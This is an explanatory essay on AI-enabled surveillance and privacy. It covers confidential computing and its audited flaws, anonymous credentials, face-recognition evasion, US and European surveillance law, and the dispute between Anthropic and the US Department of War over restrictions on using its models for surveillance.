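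If the tenants want AI to summarise a long chat, the safest choice is a model on one of their own devices, although a small model makes more mistakes than a large one on a server. A built-in assistant may use either kind. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that a Mac proofread and rewrote text locally but sent it to Apple's servers for a summary. The Mac did not show the user where the text was being processed, and had no setting to use only local models. EFF notes that Samsung offers such a setting. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can check that it runs locally by disconnecting from the internet and seeing whether it still works.

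### Cloud servers that shut out their operator

Confidential computing tries to make a large model on a company's server as private as a small one at home. It works roughly like this:

1. The server's processor sets aside a sealed area and encrypts its memory, so that the server's administrators can't read it.
2. As software loads into the area, the processor computes a fingerprint of it.
3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
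4. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software.
5. If both are correct, the phone sends a request that only the sealed area can decrypt. The software answers it and deletes it.

The last step depends on the server's software deleting data as it should, because cryptography can't guarantee deletion. Outsiders therefore need to be able to inspect the software on the list.

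Apple introduced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. In June 2026 it announced that some requests would run on Google's servers, with Intel and Nvidia chips (Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. WhatsApp's system, Private Processing, also runs Incognito Chat, a mode for conversations with Meta's assistant that "even Meta can't see", according to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026). Confer, a smaller rival chatbot from Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, keeps the user's key on the user's device, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation.

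Researchers have found flaws in all three large companies' systems. Trail of Bits, a security firm, examined WhatsApp's system before launch, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) is the most detailed public account. The Hacker News (2025) reports on an audit of Google's system, and Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes a flaw in Apple's.

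| Service | What testers found | What it could expose | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Private Processing | 28 issues, 8 of them serious | Users' messages | Fixed 16 and partly fixed 4 before launch; left 8 minor ones |
| Google Private AI Compute | A timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses | Who sent a request, in some conditions | Rated it low risk, because many users' traffic hides the pattern |
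| Apple Private Cloud Compute | A way to plant a file that redirects a server's logs | Details such as the length of a prompt and the app it came from | Fixed it and paid the finder $150,000 |

The testers had different tasks and different access, so the longer list for WhatsApp doesn't mean that its system is the least safe. The Apple researcher demonstrated the flaw only in a test environment that Apple provides.

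In two of these systems, the fingerprint did not cover everything on the server. WhatsApp's servers loaded some settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint, so a dishonest Meta employee could have used a setting to load spying software, and phones would still have accepted the report. Meta now checks those settings strictly. On Apple's servers, the fingerprint did not cover the planted file. A correct fingerprint therefore proves only that the measured part of the software is unchanged.

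Attacks on the chips are more worrying because they can produce false reports that look valid. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan server processors using only software. With that secret, an attacker can make an outdated, insecure server look fully updated. Trail of Bits had found that WhatsApp's system accepted whatever security-patch level a server reported, and Meta responded by checking the reported level against AMD's signed certificates. On a Milan chip, an attacker with the root secret could pass that check too. WhatsApp uses AMD chips, but Meta restricts which processors it trusts, so the danger depends on whether it trusts Milan chips.

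Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked newer Intel and AMD servers with a device that sits between the processor and its memory. They built it for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted a key they could use to sign false reports from an up-to-date Intel machine, and they also bypassed Nvidia's protection for AI chips. The attacker needs physical access to a server, and Intel and AMD say they don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

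The company that runs a data centre has physical access to every server in it. Confidential computing therefore protects well against outside hackers and most employees, but much less well against an operator willing to tamper with its own machines, perhaps under government pressure. Apple has tried to reduce this risk on Google's servers by keeping a public record of the hardware and requiring proof from two independent manufacturers for the most sensitive parts.

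A sealed server also limits what a company can do about dangerous users. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* points out that a company that can't read chats can't have staff moderate them, though automated checks can still run inside the sealed area. If a user of Incognito Chat described a planned shooting, no Meta employee could read the chat and call the police, as OpenAI's staff sometimes do.

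### Identifying: hiding who is talking

Encryption hides what people write but not who is writing to whom. A phone can hide its internet address from the server by sending its encrypted request through a relay run by a second company. That company sees the address but can't read the request, and the server receives the request without the address. This works as long as the relay company and the server's operator don't compare records. Fastly runs the relay for WhatsApp's AI summaries, according to NCC Group's *Meta Whatsapp Message Summarization Service* (2025). The Tor network sends web traffic through three relays in a row, which makes browsing slower.

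The timing of messages can still reveal who is talking to whom. Signal hides the sender's name from its own servers, but Ian Martiny and colleagues calculated in 2021 that the servers could link two people after as few as five messages, because each phone automatically confirms that a message has arrived.

Anonymous credentials let someone prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing a name. An issuer can make one with a blind signature, by checking a person's passport and then signing a token without seeing the token. In a toy version, every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer has a secret number, 7, and a matching public number, 3.

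1. The user picks a token, 31, and a random number, 2. She multiplies 31 by 2³, which gives 248 and leaves 17. She sends the issuer 17.
2. The issuer checks her age and raises 17 to the power of 7, which leaves 8. It sends back 8.
3. She divides by her random number and gets 4, the signature for her token.
4. She gives a website 31 and 4. The website cubes 4, which gives 64 and leaves 31, so it knows the signature is real.

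The issuer saw only 17 and 8, and the website saw only 31 and 4. Without the random number, they can't match their records. In general, with token m, random number r, public number e, secret number d and divisor n,

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r (mod n)

Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, since anyone could try every possibility in the toy version.

A system can reveal who its users are even when the mathematics behind it is sound. If an issuer signs one person's tokens with a key used for no one else, the signature identifies that person. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists changing the signing keys as a way WhatsApp's system could unmask users. Apple also uses blind signatures, so that its servers can confirm that a request comes from a real Apple device without learning whose. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's tokens, which are supposed to work once,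 worked between two and five times. The tokens also came with a value that could link one device's requests to each other, although Apple gives everything needed to link them only to the server that handles the request.

A tenant who posts anonymously about her landlord might also want to disguise her writing style. In 2012 Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt reported that when volunteers deliberately changed their style or imitated another author's, the authorship software of the time could only guess who had written the text. An AI model can now do the rewriting, but it should run on her own computer, because a chatbot company would receive the original. The personal details in her posts are now a greater danger than her style. The agents that unmasked forum users worked mostly from what people revealed about their jobs, homes and interests, so she would have to leave out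 or change those details too.

Defeating face recognition is harder still, because the software keeps improving after a photo is posted. In 2020 another University of Chicago team released Fawkes, a program that makes tiny changes to photos before people post them, so that software trained on them learns the wrong face. The next year Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that newer recognition models could identify people despite such changes. Someone who wants to identify the people in protected photos can therefore keep the photos and wait for a better model.

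Covering the face also becomes less effective as recognition software improves. The American standards agency NIST found in July 2020 that medical masks raised the best algorithms' failure rate from about 0.3 to 5 percent, and many others' to between 20 and 50 percent. By the end of that year, some developers had cut their errors on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. Bold make-up and patterned clothing can fool particular programs, but the wearer can't know which program a camera uses and will stand out to people nearby.

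### What the twelve tenants should do

| Link | What the tenants do | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Meet without phones, watches or smart glasses | Someone forgets a watch |
| Storing | Keep one set of paper notes and let messages disappear after a week | A screenshot, or the notes go missing |
| Interpreting | Use an encrypted group chat and turn off assistants' access to it | One phone still sends the chat to a server for a summary |
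| Identifying | Use nicknames in the chat and remove authors' names from shared files | A neighbour sees who comes to the meetings |
| Acting | Go public together, with spokespeople who can afford the risk | The landlord retaliates anyway, and the tenants need the law |

Most of this takes one evening to set up. The tenants should discuss anything sensitive in person and use the chat for times and places, so a leak from the chat does little damage. These precautions are probably more than enough against a landlord, although the most likely leak is a tenant who tells the landlord, and no technology prevents that. The chat offers little protection against a government that can put spyware on the tenants' phones, but the meeting without devices still works.

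A group that leaves its devices outside doesn't need a microphone jammer or make-up that defeats face recognition. Both would add little and be a nuisance at every meeting.

### Why defaults matter more than individual effort

A privacy tool that few people use can draw attention to its users. Suppose a city of a million people has 1,000 political organisers, all of whom use the same encrypted app. If the app has only 2,000 users in the city, half of them are organisers, and the police can investigate everyone who has it. If 500,000 people use it, mostly to share shopping lists and holiday photos, only one user in 500 is an organiser, even though the encryption is no stronger. Knodel and colleagues therefore list being "unremarkable" as one of the things that make an encrypted app private, and point out that no technical design can provide it without a large number of ordinary users.

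Privacy tools rarely gain many users when each person has to make an effort to use them. Before about 2011, people who wanted encrypted messages had to learn specialist tools such as PGP, and few did. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) recounts how iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal then began to encrypt private messages automatically. WhatsApp alone now has more than two billion users, most of whom never had to choose encryption. By contrast, users have to choose Incognito Chat each time.

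Defaults for AI assistants matter more in a group chat, because a single phone can expose the whole conversation. Suppose twelve tenants share a chat. If assistants can read chats unless the user objects, and half of all users turn this off, the chance that all twelve tenants have done so is 0.5¹², or one in 4,096. If assistants can read chats only with the user's permission, and one user in twenty gives it, the chance that none of the twelve has done so is 0.95¹², or 54 percent. Knodel and colleagues recommend the second default, and EFF wants phones to have a simple switch that keeps AI out of a chosen app. Even with the second default, an assistant could read the chat in nearly half of such groups, so the tenants would still need to ask one another about their settings.

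## Legal limits on monitoring

The tenants' precautions don't affect the plate reader at the end of their street or the location records their phone companies keep. Only a rule that binds whoever holds that data can limit what happens to it. Laws can restore some of the effort and expense that technology has removed from monitoring, and they can do so at different stages. A legislature can ban some sensors, such as cameras in changing rooms. It can also order whoever stores data to delete it after a set time, or require the police to get a judge's approval before searching it. Courts can refuse to hear evidence from an unlawful search, which gives the police less reason to conduct one.

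A warrant is the closest substitute for the old cost of monitoring, because the police have to justify each search separately. If an application takes ten hours of an officer's time, it costs about $500 at the FBI wages in the earlier estimate. That is trivial in a murder inquiry, but separate applications for 100,000 people who walked past a camera would cost $50 million. A language model can now draft much of the application, so the expense may not deter the police for long. But the model can't supply probable cause, which is a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and there is no such evidence for nearly all of the 100,000.

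### From a phone booth to a phone

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court used to ask mainly whether officers had trespassed, so in 1928 it let federal agents tap telephone wires outside suspects' homes. It changed course in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after FBI agents fixed a microphone to the outside of a phone booth and recorded a man placing bets. The Court said the amendment "protects people, not places". Judges have since asked whether a person had an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

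In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents in a parked car pointed a heat detector at a house in Oregon and saw that part of it was unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Supreme Court called this a search, even though the device showed only that the walls were hot. It held that officers conduct a search when they use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in. Thermal cameras that plug into phones are now available, so the rule may no longer cover them.

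Most of the justices in *Jones*, the case about the Jeep, relied on the police having physically attached the tracker. Five justices also said, in two separate opinions, that 28 days of tracking invaded the driver's privacy. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) built on those opinions. The police had obtained phone company records that placed a suspect near a string of Radio Shack robberies. The Court held that they needed a warrant for seven or more days of such records, but did not decide whether they needed one for fewer.

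### Everyone near a bank

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) settled that question for phone location data. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000, and witnesses had seen him apparently talking on a phone. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. This one had three steps:

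1. Google gave the police nameless records of all 19 users whose phones had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the half-hour before or after the robbery.
2. The police chose nine of them, and Google showed where those nine had been over two hours, inside the circle or outside it.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that obtaining a phone's location records from Google was a search, however short the period they covered. The records located a phone about every two minutes to within some 20 metres, and could show which floor it was on. The government had argued that two hours of records reveal little about anyone. Justice Elena Kagan answered that two hours can show who attended a political rally, and that officers can choose which two hours to take from a complete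 record. Such access gives the state "a virtual panopticon". An exemption for short periods would also be hard to enforce, since an officer could request the morning's records and then the afternoon's.

Justice Alito dissented, although his opinion in *Jones* about the difficulty and expense of tailing a car had helped build this line of cases. He thought that two hours was too short to count and that the third-party doctrine was a complete answer. He had also written in *Jones* that legislatures might deal with new technology better than courts.

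Under the ruling, the police would now need a warrant to obtain location data for the phones in the pub where the warehouse workers meet, and planning a lawful strike would not give them probable cause to get one. The ruling does not bind the employer, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. It also leaves open whether using plate readers or street cameras counts as a search, and the police can still act without a warrant in an emergency.

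The Court also did not decide whether the warrant in this case was adequate, leaving that to the appeals court in Virginia. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it plainly was not, because no judge supervised the second and third steps. The police first asked for further data and names for all 19 people, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. They then examined the movements of nine people, three of whom had traveled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

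Chatrie may gain nothing from winning. The trial judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but still admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. This exception weakens the rule against unlawfully obtained evidence most when a technology is new, because officers can more easily say that nobody had told them its use was forbidden.

Google had already made the question less urgent in July 2025, a year before the Court ruled, by moving these location histories from its servers to users' own devices. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. This engineering decision closed off the data whether or not police had probable cause, and Google could reverse it, though not the Court's ruling.

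### Data that companies hold, and data they sell

The third-party doctrine is the American rule that information handed to a company generally loses constitutional protection against government access. It comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court let investigators obtain a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank, reasoning that he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a caller dials.

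That reasoning would leave most of modern life unprotected, since people now give companies their diaries, photographs and records of their movements. *Chatrie* keeps the doctrine but narrows it considerably. In Kagan's words, users do not lose protection "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The opinion likens location history to emails, photos and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. Conversations with a chatbot fit that description at least as well, although the Court did not mention them.

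Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked why bank records should still be different, and whether the Court was giving the doctrine "a quiet burial". He would treat the data as the user's property. A car handed to a valet still belongs to its owner, and so might a diary stored by Google. This approach would protect bank and pharmacy records only if the customer owns them, which is less clear than it is for a diary.

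Lower courts now have to work out the limits. Before the *Chatrie* ruling, law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson said in Bolts' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once Surveillance* (2026) that two courts had recently let police get people's search histories without a warrant. *Chatrie* puts those decisions in doubt. Police already get warrants for email, largely because Google's lawyers demanded them.

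Agencies can avoid this question by buying data instead of demanding it. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned records that the police had obtained through legal demands. Data brokers sell locations gathered from phone apps to anyone who will pay, and agencies have argued that buying what any customer can buy is not a search. The FBI intends to keep buying such data, according to Schneier and Cohn. The agencies' argument looks weaker after *Chatrie*, since the intrusion the Court described is the same whether Google is ordered to hand over the records or a broker sells them. But brokers sell the data voluntarily, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on purchases.

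Legislatures can settle faster than courts whether agencies may buy data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The U.S. House of Representatives voted in April 2024 to forbid such purchases, but the Senate never took up the bill. Montana passed a similar law for its own police in 2025. Neither measure would stop private buyers. In 2021, a Catholic news site used commercially available app data to report that a senior American priest had used a gay dating app and visited gay bars, and he resigned.

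### Why so few challenges reach a judge

Katz, Kyllo, Jones, Carpenter and Chatrie were all criminal defendants. They could challenge the surveillance because prosecutors had used the results against them. The other 18 people near the credit union had no trial at which to object, and someone who only suspects surveillance usually can't get a court to hear a challenge.

American federal courts hear a case only if the person suing can show an injury, a requirement called standing. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued over the Army's programme of watching civilians, and the Supreme Court held that the chilling effect of knowing the programme existed was not enough of an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued over foreign surveillance by the National Security Agency. Some had started flying abroad to talk to clients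 and sources face to face. A little over three months before Snowden's leaks began, the Court ruled five to four that they could not prove anyone had intercepted their communications, and that they could not create an injury by spending money on precautions against one.

Eddington (2026), in *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, describes a closed loop in which people can't sue unless they prove that the government watched them, but the government keeps the proof secret. A leak can provide that proof. One of the documents Edward Snowden leaked showed that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of Verizon's business customers, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU sued, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme. Congress ended that form of bulk collection the same year.

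The Wikimedia Foundation, the plaintiff for which Penney wrote his declaration, nearly got its case heard without such a document. In 2021 an appeals court accepted that the foundation had enough evidence of interception to get past the standing requirement, but it dismissed the case because trying it would expose state secrets.

The Wikipedia figures are too shaky to prove the chilling effect that judges called speculative, although Eddington thinks that research by Penney and others has since proved it. Even perfect statistics would not show that a particular plaintiff had kept quiet. Eddington has better evidence in the government's admission to its own privacy watchdog that it had never assessed whether this surveillance chills speech, because it had "no reliable way to do so". The government is therefore in a weak position to insist that the people harmed measure the effect themselves.

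The European Court of Human Rights applies a less strict test than *Laird*. Since 1978 it has let people challenge secret surveillance laws without proving that they were watched, provided that the law could apply to them and they have no effective remedy at home. American labour law is also less strict. It forbids employers to spy on union organising, or even to give workers the impression that they are doing so, because the impression alone can scare people out of joining. The warehouse workers could therefore complain about a manager who hinted at knowing what they had said in the pub. The law has no fines for this, so if nobody had lost a job or pay, the most they could win is an order for the company to stop and to post a notice saying so.

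### Section 702 after its expiry date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act authorizes the surveillance in *Clapper*. Section 702 lets agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. When one of those foreigners writes to an American, the agencies get the American's messages too, and the FBI can search the collection for that American by name without a warrant.

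Congress set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*). Republicans who wanted more privacy helped defeat renewals of five years and 18 months, and Congress instead passed two short extensions, the second for 45 days (Michigan Public, 2026). Democratic support then collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The authority lapsed on 12 June.

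Collection under FISA Section 702 continued because orders already in force last until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court had reportedly approved a year's worth of orders in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups want a warrant requirement first. By 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to put a renewal into the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

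If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to ask the court for a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the person is a foreign power or its agent. There were 349,823 targets in 2025. The court has 11 judges, so if the government applied for all of them, each judge would have to decide about 127 applications every working day. The work required would keep the government from filing most of these applications, including some that concern real threats. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702.

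The FBI's searches for information about Americans show that much smaller obstacles can matter. By one count, the bureau ran up to 3.4 million such searches in 2021. It then changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching this collection, which the software had previously included by default. By a slightly stricter count, the searches fell to 119,383 in 2022. Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures into law in 2024, and that year's total was 5,518. The total rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, an increase the intelligence director's office described as slight. These are the government's own figures, and they don't measure whether the remaining searches were justified.

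A warrant rule would leave foreigners as exposed as before, and it might not cover some AI searches. The proposals in Congress apply to searches that use an American's name or other identifying term. An analyst could instead ask a model to read the whole collection and list everyone who seems to be planning a protest. The list might include Americans even though the analyst's request named no one.

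### State and city rules, and whether police obey them

The effects of different rules are easiest to see with license plate readers, because American states regulate them so differently. Suppose a plate reader stands outside a union hall, and one worker drives there every Tuesday evening.

| Who sets the limit | How long plate records last | The worker's visits on file |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, by law | Three minutes, unless the plate matches a list | None |
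| Flock, by default since August 2026 | Seven days (30 before that) | 1 (4 or 5 before that) |
| San Jose, California | 30 days | 4 or 5 |
| North Carolina, by law | 90 days | 12 or 13 |

Police in New Hampshire can still find a stolen car, because the software compares each license plate with a list as the car passes, but they can't look up later who visits a place every Tuesday. Ferguson writes in Bolts that tracking is impossible there because the data it needs does not exist. This also means police can't look back for a car that nobody knew was important at the time, such as one that circled a house the week before a murder.

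A recent New Mexico law forbids the police to send license plate data to forces in other states, or to use it for immigration enforcement or against people seeking an abortion. About two dozen places, most of them cities, require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before the police get it. A number of cities, beginning with San Francisco in 2019, have banned the police from using face recognition.

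Compliance has been patchy where officials have checked it. California has restricted the sharing of license plate data since 2016. In 2020 its state auditor examined four police and sheriff's departments and found that none fully followed the law. The Los Angeles police had no plate-reader policy and held 320 million images, 99.9 percent of which showed vehicles that were not on a watch list when photographed. In 2025 the state's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for continuing to share plate data with police in other states. The same year, Illinois, which bars the use of its plate data for immigration enforcement, found that the plate-reader company Flock had given federal border officers access.

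Police have also used face recognition despite legal limits on it. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that, after their cities banned the technology, San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches and Austin police had received results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times. New Orleans allowed face recognition only for particular suspects in violent crimes, but its police received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years.

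Five searches in San Francisco over five years is very few for a city of 800,000 people, and without the ban there would surely have been more. These cases show that such rules usually fail when the agency they cover deals with another agency or a private company that they do not bind. The cases come from places with auditors, logs or reporters, so the true record may be worse.

### Europe, Britain and China

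The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of monitoring since February 2025. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Police may not use AI to identify people in public places in real time by their faces or other bodily features, except to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to stop an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, a national law has to allow the use, and a judge or independent authority has to approve it. In urgent cases, approval can come up to 24 hours afterward.

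The EU AI Act's ban covers only live identification. Police may search recorded footage for a face under looser conditions, though a person deciding whether to join a march has as much to fear from being identified later as from being identified on the spot. Attending a banned Pride march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes that can justify live identification, so using live face recognition against the marchers in Budapest would have broken the Act. The rules on searching recorded footage had not yet taken effect at the time of the march. The Act also exempts national security.

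The EU's AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text, according to European Commission guidelines. A headset that judged whether a cashier sounded cheerful would therefore be illegal in Paris, but this ban would not apply to software like Aware's, which estimates the mood of a workforce from its chat messages. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems and would not change its bans on emotion inference and other prohibited uses.

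Europe's general data-protection law, the GDPR, covers more of ordinary business. Companies need a lawful reason to hold personal data, may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose and must delete it when they no longer need it. Ferguson notes that the GDPR does not limit law enforcement, which comes under a separate and looser EU directive. The GDPR is also difficult to enforce abroad. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of faces from the web, and regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it a total of more than €90 million. Clearview has no office in the EU, disputes that the law applies to it and has shown little sign of paying.

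Britain's surveillance laws look strict but leave wide gaps for its intelligence agencies. Privacy International says the government continues to exempt the agencies from many of its AI rules. One gap comes from a 2024 law that gives the agencies an easier way to keep and examine large datasets if the people in them have little or no expectation of privacy, as with material already public. A judge approves a category of data, and the agency can then add datasets to it. This made sense when a public post revealed only its contents, but the deanonymization tests showed that a model can identify a writer by name from a few dozen such posts. A dataset can therefore expose the people in it even if each item meets the law's privacy condition.

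China's rules on face recognition took effect in June 2025. Organisations may use the technology only if they have a specific purpose and a real need for it. They may not make it the only way to prove identity if another method would do, which gives residents of an apartment block good grounds to demand a key card. They may not install it in hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms, and must register with the authorities once they hold 100,000 people's face data. The rules do little to limit the police cameras that Beraja and colleagues studied, because the rules, which the police helped write, allow face recognition in public places for public security.

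### Protecting places, data or uses

These laws work in different ways. *Kyllo* protects a place, the EU's ban on reading emotions protects against the use of certain data, and New Mexico's law forbids certain uses. Cheap software that can deduce private facts from seemingly harmless data affects each of them differently.

A rule that protects a place is easy to understand, and nobody has to decide whether what happens there is sensitive. An officer who opens a front door an inch and sees only a rug has still searched the house. But the protection does not cover data once it leaves the house. Under *Kyllo*, the police would very probably need a warrant to aim their own Wi-Fi sensor at a bedroom, though if the household's internet company already detects movement there, its terms may let it share that information with them.

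Laws that protect a private space may not protect the same information outside it. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not confidential, even though he later gave them to his lawyers. If he had asked his lawyer the same questions in person, prosecutors could not have read them. Similarly, the polling booth still hides the ballot, but a political party that can predict someone's vote from their purchases and friends has less need to see it.

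AI inference most weakens laws that protect only listed kinds of data. Suppose a law forbids employers to collect records of union membership. A model could still estimate membership from data the law doesn't cover, such as where people park on Tuesdays, who eats lunch together and who has stopped joking with the foreman. Lawmakers can widen the list, but as inference improves, almost any data could reveal almost anything, and a list that covered all data would ban ordinary records such as shop receipts.

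| What the rule controls | What cheap inference does to it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing in a place | Little, while nothing leaves the place | Devices inside send data out |
| Listed kinds of data | Lets a watcher deduce the fact from unlisted data | Narrow definitions |
| How long data lasts | Little, since deleted data can't be read later | Someone copies it first |
| What people may do with a fact | Nothing, since the rule applies however they learned it | Secret misuse |

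In principle, rules on how information is used hold up best when AI can infer that information. An employer who sacks a worker for organising breaks the law whether the name came from a spy, a membership list or a model's guess. In practice, these rules have the same weakness as the whistleblower laws, since they apply only once the watcher already has the information. They also do less to protect speech, because a promise not to misuse a recording reassures only people who trust it.

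Not collecting data, or deleting it within minutes, is the sounder protection against inference methods that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't require predicting what people will be able to infer with later models, and it still works if a worse government takes over. But banks, hospitals and phone companies have to keep some records to do their work. For those records, the best available protections are a warrant rule and limits on use, which protect better together than either does alone. If each failed independently one time in ten, both would fail one time in a hundred. The real figure would be higher, because an agency that ignores one rule is more likely to ignore the other.

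## Refusals by AI companies and models to carry out surveillance

Someone has to go through the data that the law lets a government keep, and officials have sometimes refused. In 2004 senior people at the US Justice Department threatened to resign over a secret programme that collected Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. *All Lawful Use*, an essay by anonymous critics of military AI contracts, recounts that some officials who didn't know what the programme was also threatened to resign, because they assumed it was bad. In response, the government moved the programme under the surveillance court, but the bulk collection of phone records continued until Congress ended it in 2015.

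If AI takes over surveillance work from human analysts, the companies that supply it can refuse to sell it for that purpose or train their models to decline. Far fewer people would then decide whether to refuse. Analysts may disagree about whether to take part, and one of them may go to a newspaper, but copies of a model would probably all respond the same way because they share the same training.

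### Anthropic and the Department of War

The first big test was a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

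Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions. It could not read or block the department's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", and that existing law was not written with this in mind. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

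Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it three days to accept. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Hegseth might instead treat Claude as essential to the military and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic provide it without restrictions.

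Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including non-military work. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract wording, and wrote "I think we are very close here".

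### Two laws and two rulings

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, Section 3252 | A supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
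| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The California judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority of the judges in Washington instead held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

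The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remained in force in late 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory might come too late for Anthropic to win back the work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October.

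### The government's case

An army can't safely depend on a supplier that may withdraw its product during a war. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel supports Anthropic's refusal but says a sensible defence secretary might have turned the deal down too. Patel imagines Elon Musk selling the military access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, while reserving the right to cut it off if he decides that Congress has not authorised a war. This could let one businessman stop a military operation, even though the condition sounds reasonable.

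Michael gave two reasons to fear this from Anthropic. He said its leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation that press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

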